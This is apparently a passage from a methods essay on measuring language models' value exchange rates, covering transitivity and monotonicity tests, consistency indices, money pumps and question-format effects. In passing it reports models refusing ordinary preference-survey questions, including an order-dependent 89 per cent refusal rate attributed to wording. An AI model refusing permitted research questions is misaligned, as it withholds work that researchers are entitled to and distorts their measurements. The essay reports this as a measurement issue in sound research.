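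More answers have the opposite effect on the strict monotonicity test. The earlier example of a curve that rises in equal steps from 0.35 to 0.65 fails about 96 per cent of the time with 20 answers per step, but only about 7 per cent of the time with 1,000. A study that collects more answers will therefore tend to find more failures in a test of exact equality, and fewer in a test of strict order, than a smaller study of the same model.

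The size of a violation needs its own measure, in units that matter for the exchange rate. For a curve, this could be the largest fall in choice probability and whether that fall crosses one half. For three exchange rates, it is the chain error. For a cycle, a simple choice is the smallest amount by which any of its preference probabilities exceeds one half. If A beats B with probability 0.90, B beats C with 0.80 and C beats A with 0.52, lowering the last probability by just over 0.02 would remove the cycle. The cycle would be much more serious if the last probability were 0.85.

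An average shortfall combines how often triples violate a condition with how large the violations are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports how far triples fall short of strong stochastic transitivity on average, counting triples that satisfy the condition as zero. An average shortfall of 3 percentage points could mean that every triple falls short by 3 points or that one in ten falls short by 30 and the rest satisfy the condition. The second case is far worse for anyone who wants to use the triples that fall short.

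### Why overlapping triples are not separate tests

Triples share pairs, so one odd choice can produce several violations. With seven options, every pair belongs to five triples. If a model follows a ranking except for one reversed pair, the number of cycles depends on how far apart the two options are. Reversing neighbours creates no cycle, because the result is another ranking, while reversing the first and last options creates five. Among 500 outcomes, a single reversed choice can create up to 498 cycles.

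In the third block of the moral choices, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced three cycles in one order of the options. All three include the choice between a runner who takes a shortcut to win a marathon and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Reversing that choice would remove all three cycles and leave a complete ranking.

Confidence intervals should reflect this overlap. If the 2,100 triples were independent, the interval around 1.9 per cent would run from 1.3 to 2.4 per cent. An interval based on the variation between the 60 sets runs from 1.1 to 2.6 per cent. Even this wider interval is probably too narrow, because the five models judged the same acts. Ford and colleagues warn of a similar overlap in their price tests, where both paths between two offers share one direct answer.

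### Refusals, unreadable answers and missing switches

Researchers usually drop answers they can't read, which is harmless only when such answers are rare. Ford and colleagues lost one answer out of 27,000. In the moral choices, the two permitted answers averaged a combined probability of at least 0.98 for every model, and Gemini never assigned more than 0.074 per cent probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither". Buchanan and Foster's completeness index is the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu. Reporting it next to the violation rate lets readers see how much the researchers discarded.

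Low limits on response length can make unreadable answers common. In pilot runs with GPT-OSS 120B, Ford and colleagues could read only 67.8 per cent of answers when they limited each response to 400 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 93.3 per cent at 1,200 tokens and 100 per cent at 2,000. *Incoherent Values?* set limits of 150 to 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning on and 3,000 for the other reasoning models. It leaves unreadable answers out of its calculations but doesn't report how many there were, so readers can't tell whether the short limit affected GPT-5.4's scores.

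Dropped answers can also undo the correction for position bias. *Incoherent Values?* pools the answers from both orders of the options. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and it answers all ten times when the ladder outcome comes first but refuses five of the ten times when it comes second. The pooled share for the ladder outcome is 10 out of 15, or 0.67, although the model has shown no preference between the outcomes. Calculating the share for each order and averaging the two gives the correct 0.50.

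Refusals in transitivity tests are likely to lower the reported violation rate, because a model may be more likely to refuse close choices, which are where cycles occur. One refused pair among seven options removes five of the 35 triples. A researcher can report a range to show how much this matters. If 10 of 100 triples contain a refusal and 9 of the other 90 are cycles, the reported rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could be from 9 to 19 per cent.

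Another option is to ask again after a refusal. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) allowed three attempts at each moral question before marking the answer as missing. Retrying reduces the number of missing answers, but it replaces a refusal with whatever the model says when it happens to comply, so the results should include the number of retries.

The violation rate also depends on whether it counts curves that never switch, even though the model answered every question on them. Suppose that out of 100 curves, 40 never switch, 45 switch once in the right direction and 15 switch back and forth. The rate of back-and-forth switching is 15 per cent of all curves but 25 per cent of the curves that switch at all. The method yields a usable exchange rate for 45 per cent of all curves. Leaving out the curves that never switch also changes the chance level. With seven questions,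 each answered once, random choices pass the monotonicity check 8 times in 128 if those curves count and 6 times in 126 if they don't.

### The fewest choices to drop

Economists have long measured how far a person's choices are from consistency. The Houtman–Maks index is based on the smallest number of choices that a researcher must drop for a single preference ordering to fit the rest. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) interprets this as the number of "mistakes" made by an otherwise rational person.

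If a model answers A, A, B, A, B, B, B as the stake rises, dropping either the third or the fourth answer leaves a single switch, so the count is one out of seven. For a set of pairwise choices, the researcher looks for the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of them. The cycles listed for the moral choices show that 20 of the 24 failing sets need one choice dropped and the other four need two. So although 40 per cent of the sets fail, dropping 28 of the 1,260 choices, or 2.2 per cent, would make all 60 sets consistent.

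The index appears in two opposite forms. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, describe it in words as the share of observations removed, but their formula gives the share kept. If one choice out of 21 is dropped, the index is 4.8 per cent in the first form and 95.2 per cent in the second. They also note that the index is hard to compute for large data sets. A computer can check all 5,040 rankings of seven options, but it cannot check every ranking of hundreds of outcomes.

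The index only counts choices, so it doesn't reflect their strength. Dropping a choice that the model makes 51 per cent of the time counts the same as dropping one it makes every time.

### Afriat's efficiency index

Afriat's index measures the size of an inconsistency as a share of a budget. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends it as one way to evaluate language models without needing correct answers. The index requires data in which the chooser repeatedly divides a known budget between goods at known prices.

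Suppose a shopper has $12. When apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other combination would have cost only $9. The first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers 2 apples and 5 loaves, and the second suggests the opposite.

The index is the largest fraction to which all the budgets can be cut so that the contradiction disappears. Each budget here is 12 dollars, and each alternative costs 9. If the budgets are cut to just under 9 dollars, neither alternative is affordable, so neither purchase shows a preference over the other. The index is therefore 9/12 = 0.75, while a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Removing one of the two comparisons is enough to remove the contradiction, so if one alternative had cost 11.40 dollars instead of 9, the index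 would be 11.40/12 = 0.95.

Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when choices are inconsistent, if an alternative costs exactly as much as the budget. Drawing prices at random avoids this. Another option is a money-pump index, which measures how much a trader could gain from the inconsistency. In the example, a trader who bought each combination where it costs 9 dollars and sold it to the shopper for 12 would gain 6 dollars, or 25 per cent of the 24 dollars the shopper spends.

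A high efficiency index can be weak evidence of consistency when there are few budgets. A shopper who divided the money at random in the two situations above would be inconsistent only one time in nine and would have an average index of 0.98. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 in choices about risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews points out that those choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and expects richer choices to be a harder test.

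Seror compared each model with random choices from the same menus. In 161 rounds, 39 models answered five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each round offered 100 combinations of answers, restricted like a budget so that changing one answer required changing others. Seven models, including early-2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, were more consistent than 95 per cent of the random data sets. If all 39 had chosen randomly, about two would have passed this test, so some models did have consistent preferences, but 32 failed. These results support Seror's claim of a "surprising degree of coherence" less strongly than the phrase suggests.

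Forced choices between two fixed outcomes have no prices or budgets, so Afriat's efficiency index doesn't apply to most studies of moral exchange rates. The index works by shrinking budgets, which makes sense when more of each good is better. The best answer on a survey scale is often somewhere in the middle, so *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses the Houtman–Maks index instead. A researcher who wanted to use Afriat's index for lives could have a model divide a fixed budget between treating patients in two countries, and vary the cost per patient.

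### What a report should state

To make a violation rate interpretable, a report should state:

- what kind of choice the model made, and how many of the choices were close;
- the unit counted, the number of units, and the number of options per set or steps per series;
- the rate that random answers would produce in the same design, including the effect of ties;
- the number of answers per question, and how the researchers combined wordings and orders of the options (averaging before the test can hide cycles or create them);
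- the size of the violations, and how many of them reverse a choice;
- the number of refusals, unreadable answers and retries, and what the researchers did with them;
- the number of series with no switch, separately from those with one switch and those with several;
- a confidence interval that allows for shared pairs, texts and answers.

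## What violations mean for treating a switch point as a stable value

A violation shows that no single exchange rate fits all of a model's choices, but it doesn't show why, and what a researcher can still claim depends on the reason. If the model's answers vary because two options are nearly equal, it may have a rate that the study measured imprecisely, and collecting more answers would help. A model that refuses to trade at any stake has no exchange rate.

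There are six main explanations, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Pattern in the choices | Test that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise near indifference | Small falls close to one half, at a different stake in each run | Repeat the series with independent answers |
| Position bias | A plateau at one half | Analyse each order of the options separately |
| Several rankings mixed together | Plateaus at other heights, such as 0.6, in both orders | Check whether the same heights recur for other pairs of goods |
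| A limit that the model will not cross | No switch at any stake, whatever the wording | Raise the stake a thousandfold, and check that the model prefers more of the good to less |
| Dependence on question format | A consistent rate in each format, but different rates across formats | Ask about the same goods in both formats |
| Options that are not precisely comparable | A range of stakes in which a small improvement to either option doesn't settle the choice | Improve each option slightly in turn |

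More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

### Noise, position bias and mixed rankings

If a fall comes from noise, the stake at which it appears should vary from run to run. If the fall is equally likely at each of the six steps of a seven-point curve, it will appear at the same step in two independent runs one time in six, and in all of five runs about one time in 1,300.

A fall that recurs at the same stake may still come from the wording of that step. *Incoherent Values?* argues against plain noise as the explanation, because the models usually gave decisive answers that were inconsistent across a ladder. But it also acknowledges that the models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring versions of an outcome.

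Position bias is easier to identify, because its plateau disappears when the researcher looks at each order of the options separately.

Mixing sets of values can't by itself make a model switch back and forth. Suppose a model chooses between one A and some number of B. In 60 per cent of its answers it values one A at 5 B, and in the other 40 per cent at 200 B. The share of answers choosing B rises to 0.6 above 5 B and to 1 above 200 B. It could fall only if the mix changed with the number of B, because neither set of values favours B less when there is more of it. The switch point is 5 B, where the share passes one half, but that is wrong by a factor of 40 for answers based on the second valuation.

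A mixture can, however, produce chain errors. Suppose a model uses three sets of values equally often, and the rates in each hold at any quantity:

| | B equal to one A | C equal to one B | C equal to one A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second set | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Third set | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Switch points of the mixture | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The rates multiply correctly within every set. But each of the mixture's switch points is the middle value in its column, so multiplying the first two gives 4 C for one A, while the direct comparison gives 10 C. A model with clean curves and large chain errors may therefore be mixing several consistent sets of values.

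### Limits that no stake overcomes

*Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two kinds of limit distinguished by James Griffin. In trumping, any amount of A is worth more than any amount of B. In discontinuity, enough of A is worth more than any amount of B, but a smaller amount of A may not be. A researcher can tell them apart by reducing the amount of A. If a model chooses 100 A over any number of B but treats one A as equal to 30 B, it has an exchange rate for small amounts of A but not for large ones.

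Either limit produces a flat curve, as does ignoring the stake, so the researcher should check that the model prefers 100 B to 10 B when those are the only options.

Firm rules can also make answers very steady. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a sure outcome and a gamble in realistic scenarios. In three scenarios where the gamble's low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, changes to the prompt moved the switch point by only 1 to 6 per cent of the distance between the gamble's worst and best outcomes. In three others, where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, the switch point moved by 15 to 24 per cent.

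The researchers tentatively suggest that answers are steady when a scenario leaves only one defensible rule to follow. If so, the steady switch point in the bridge scenario shows where that rule applies, not how much weight the model gives to closing the bridge.

A refusal to answer is weaker evidence of a limit. When the question was how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option came first. A firm limit would not depend on the order. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the refusals were reactions to the wording.

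### Options without a precise exchange rate

Some pairs of options may have no exact rate at all. The usual case for this is the small-improvement argument. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

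If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one. By step 3, this is false, so the careers are not equally good. By step 1, neither is better than the other.

Philosophers disagree about the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some argue that either one career is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others argue that "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Griffin and Derek Parfit proposed that such options are roughly equal. Ruth Chang proposed that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. This dispute makes little difference to measurement, because even if an exact rate exists that the chooser doesn't know, the chooser's answers can't reveal it.

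*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes the same pattern in preferences. A person has no preference between A and B, and still has none when either one is slightly improved, even though they prefer the improved version of each to the original. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening".

Hare also asked what such a person should do when a coin toss decides which option they get. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two careers and a salary increase of one dollar:

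| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened gamble | Poet, plus 1 dollar | Lawyer, plus 1 dollar |

Whichever way the coin lands, the person has no preference between the two outcomes. If it lands heads, for example, they have no preference between being a lawyer and being a slightly better-paid poet. This suggests they may choose either gamble. But the sweetened gamble gives the same chance of each career and an extra dollar.

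Francis and Gustafsson argue that the person should choose the sweetened gamble. Both gambles offer the same prospects of a fulfilling career, and the sweetened one pays more. A person can therefore lack an exact rate between money and fulfilment and still have a clear preference when the choice involves no trade-off between them.

This is also why a chooser without exact rates need not be irrational. Such a person may know what counts in favour of each career without being able to weigh higher pay precisely against more fulfilling work. They can still prefer every improved option to the original and avoid preference cycles. Francis and Gustafsson note, however, that it is far from clear whether rationality permits such gaps.

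Most experiments force a language model to choose even when it has no preference. Suppose a model prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. It may pick A over B and then B over A+. Together with its choice of A+ over A, these answers form the cycle that *Incoherent Values?* treats as a sign of incoherent values, but only the choice of A+ over A expresses a preference.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model may be indifferent between two options when it chooses the same letter in both orders. Slightly improving one option can test this. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and 3,000 dollars. If it valued them exactly equally and prefers 3,100 dollars to 3,000, it should choose 3,100 dollars over the car in both orders. If it kept answering "A" in both orders at 3,100, 3,500 and 4,000 dollars, the car would have a range of prices.

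### When a preference cycle costs something

Philosophers often defend the view that preference cycles are irrational with a money-pump argument, in which a trader exploits the cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | 5,000 dollars |
| B | Associate professor | 5,500 dollars |
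| C | Assistant professor | 6,000 dollars |

The academic prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank is worth more to them than 500 dollars. But they prefer C to A because the salary difference between those two is 1,000 dollars. Starting with contract A, they pay the dean 20 dollars to switch to C, another 20 to switch to B, and another 20 to return to A, so they have lost 60 dollars and hold the same contract as before.

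An academic who knows all the offers in advance can sometimes avoid this. Suppose only the last swap costs money. When the dean offers B in exchange for C, the academic can foresee that they would then pay to swap B for A. They are therefore choosing between keeping C and ending up with A minus the fee. They prefer C, so they keep it and pay nothing.

Foresight doesn't help if the dean changes the order of the offers. The academic again starts with A, and the dean first offers to end the negotiation and let them keep A for a fee. If they decline, the dean offers B, and if they decline that too, C. They could keep A for free by declining everything. But they know they would accept C if it were offered, because they prefer it to A. They would therefore accept B, because they prefer it to C. The first offer is then a choice between A minus the fee and B, and they pay the fee.

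Before a cycle leads to a loss of this kind, several conditions must hold:

- The chooser must be willing to pay something for each option it prefers.
- Its preferences must stay the same throughout the offers.
- It must make the trades in practice, as well as state the preferences.
- Each decision must depend only on the options still available, and not on what the chooser has already given up.

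The loss shows that the chooser is irrational only if the chooser also knew all the offers in advance, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do.

The cycles researchers have found in language models don't show that these conditions hold, because the models usually answered separate questions about hypothetical outcomes, with nothing to trade and no information about later offers. A preference with a choice probability of 0.51 might disappear once the swap carried a fee. Even if a model accepted each swap with probability 0.6 despite the fee, it would accept three in a row only 22 per cent of the time.

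A gap in preference is harder to exploit than a cycle. A chooser with no preference between A and B, or between B and A minus a dollar, might swap A for B and then B for A minus a dollar, and end up a dollar worse off. But nothing forces it to make the second swap, and if it keeps B, the trader gains nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* constructs a longer series of offers that does force a loss, but that argument needs a further principle about avoiding possible losses. As Francis and Gustafsson point out, money pumps against gaps in preference require more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

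### What each result supports

A failed check rarely makes the data useless. It usually limits the researcher to a weaker claim:

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A clear choice in both orders and several wordings | A direction of preference at those quantities |
| Clear choices between all pairs that fit one order | A ranking, without distances |
| The same choice at every stake up to 100 B | A limit, such as "one A is worth more than 100 B" |
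| Several switches that survive repetition and rewording | Directions of preference at individual stakes, but no exchange rate |
| One rise through one half, but with a plateau or with different rates by different routes | A range of rates |
| One sharp switch, with matching chained rates and little change across wordings and formats | A single rate for the quantities and settings tested |

A claim such as "GPT-4o prefers 10,000 dollars to a car" states a direction of preference and needs no exchange rate. "The model values one A at 20 C" is a much stronger claim, because it also predicts choices that the researcher hasn't tested.

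### An example where the honest answer is a range

Suppose a researcher measures the rate between A and C directly and through B, and each switch point has a standard error of 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. The researcher chains at matched quantities, so a rate that changes with the quantity can't explain a difference. The invented results are:

| Route | Switch points | C equal to one A | 95 per cent interval |
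|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One A equals 20 C | 20 | 16 to 24 |
| Through B | One A equals 10 B, and 10 B equal 40 C | 40 | 30 to 53 |

The chain error is 2. Its logarithm is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.17. That is about four standard errors from zero, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

The researcher should give both estimates rather than their average, and report that one A equals between 16 and 53 C, depending on the comparison. The average on a logarithmic scale is 28 C, which lies outside both intervals, so neither set of choices supports it.

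Both routes support the firm conclusion that the model values one A at more than 10 C and less than 60 C. But the direct switch point implies that the model would choose 30 C over one A, while the chained rate implies that one A is worth at least 30 C. The direct rate better predicts how the model would answer that question, but it doesn't establish how much the model values A in general.

The range also differs from an ordinary confidence interval because more answers would narrow the two intervals towards 20 and 40 without bringing the two estimates together. To reconcile them, the researcher would need to find out why they differ, for example by checking both routes for position bias or rewording the questions about B.

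### Steady answers can come from a calculation

A model can also give a steady switch point because it applies a formula to the numbers in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues found signs of this in choices between a gamble over tokens and a sure payment. The switch point in such a choice is the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the model treats as equal to the gamble.

The gamble, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, pays 10 tokens on average. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and it generally became steadier as well. A model that calculated the average exactly and took the sure payment in a tie would choose the gamble over 9 tokens and the sure payment at 10, so the fitted curve would put the switch at about 9.5. If it chose the gamble in a tie, the result would be 10.5. The first decimal place therefore reflects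 the spacing of the payments more than it reflects the model.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly choose the option with the higher expected value, or average payoff. The average payoff is the same however the question is worded. Consistent with this, older models came closer to the average payoff when they saw all the sure payments together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the average easier to calculate.

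Better arithmetic explains only part of this. In the realistic scenarios and one of the token gambles, most of the older models also calculated the expected value, usually correctly, and then chose against it because of details in the scenario. Newer models acted on the calculation more often. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. These figures come from the models' written explanations, which may not show what determined their choices.

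Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the trend, although one passage in the paper describes it as "substantially more stable than the other models". The paper's own table shows the opposite. Its figures measure how far the switch point varied, so higher numbers mean less stability. They are in tokens:

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Highest of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
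| Nothing (standard deviation over repeated answers) | 0.312 | 0.034 |
| An added sentence that should not matter | 0.907 | 0.001 |
| Sure payments shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest figure on every measure in the table. The paper's introduction also calls it an exception because its choices depended more on the subject, and that description fits the table better than the passage does.

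A switch point that is steady at one stake may shift at another. In gambles over dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average payoff was 10 dollars. At 10 million dollars, it accepted a sure payment about 8 per cent below the average, even though the prompt stated the average. The discount grew from about 5 to 15 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

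The less steady model may also be responding more to the goods themselves. In one scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. In a published answer, Claude Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is accurate, a higher number of independent decisions is not an improvement for this model. A switch in the "wrong" direction would then show that the researcher had misjudged which outcome the model prefers.

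Steady certainty equivalents are also not evidence of monotonicity, because the fitted curve behind them hides any back-and-forth switching. In the token experiments that varied who would benefit, the researchers checked monotonicity separately and excluded the largest shift they found, 4.12 tokens for Qwen3 8B, because its curve failed the check.

### Consistent rates that differ between formats

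The consumer-price experiments suggest that different question formats can give different rates even when the answers within each format are consistent. Research on people shows that it is hard to tell whether such a difference is real. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares choices between a safer and a riskier option with valuations, in which people state the amount that would make two options equally attractive.

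Suppose someone can have either 14 dollars or a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars. They choose the 14 dollars 90 per cent of the time, but their valuations rank it higher only 60 per cent of the time. Under the researchers' basic assumptions, one stable preference can explain both figures, because both are above 50 per cent and choices and valuations may be subject to different amounts of noise. If the valuations ranked the 14 dollars higher only 40 per cent of the time, one stable preference could not explain both figures.

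Group data are harder to interpret because people differ. Using only group percentages and their strongest assumptions, O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stable preferences in 20 per cent of 323 earlier experiments and 12 per cent of 424 more recent ones. The recent data also included choices and valuations from the same people. When they used these linked data and made further assumptions about the shape of the noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groupings. A test that finds no difference between formats may therefore be too weak to detect one.

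A single language model is more like one person than a group, unless it mixes several rankings. Researchers can therefore ask it the same questions many times in both formats and check whether most answers favor the same option in each.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also change its exchange rates. In an online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika said that reasoning brought the rates much closer to 1. Mazeika compared the results without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that the models do not have a single scale of values for every setting.

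Mazeika gave no figures in the discussion, but suppose one A equals 10 B when the model answers without reasoning and 1.5 B when it reasons. The model could pass both checks in each mode, switching exactly once and giving perfectly transitive rates, yet the two rates would differ by a factor of almost seven. Their geometric mean, about 3.9, would describe neither mode. The researcher should report both rates and the mode each comes from.

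Even a rate that stays the same in every mode may not measure how a model values the lives being compared. In the same discussion, a critic pointed out that the prompt asks which state of the world the model prefers, so the model's answer can depend on what else an outcome implies. For example, news that someone in Nigeria was saved from malaria is simply good news, because the disease is common there. The same news from the United States, where malaria is rare, also implies that someone caught it there, perhaps in an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria while valuing both lives equally. The original experiment concerned terminal illness in general, so this example does not explain its results. But a model that reasoned this way could pass both checks even though its rate would not be the relative value of two lives.
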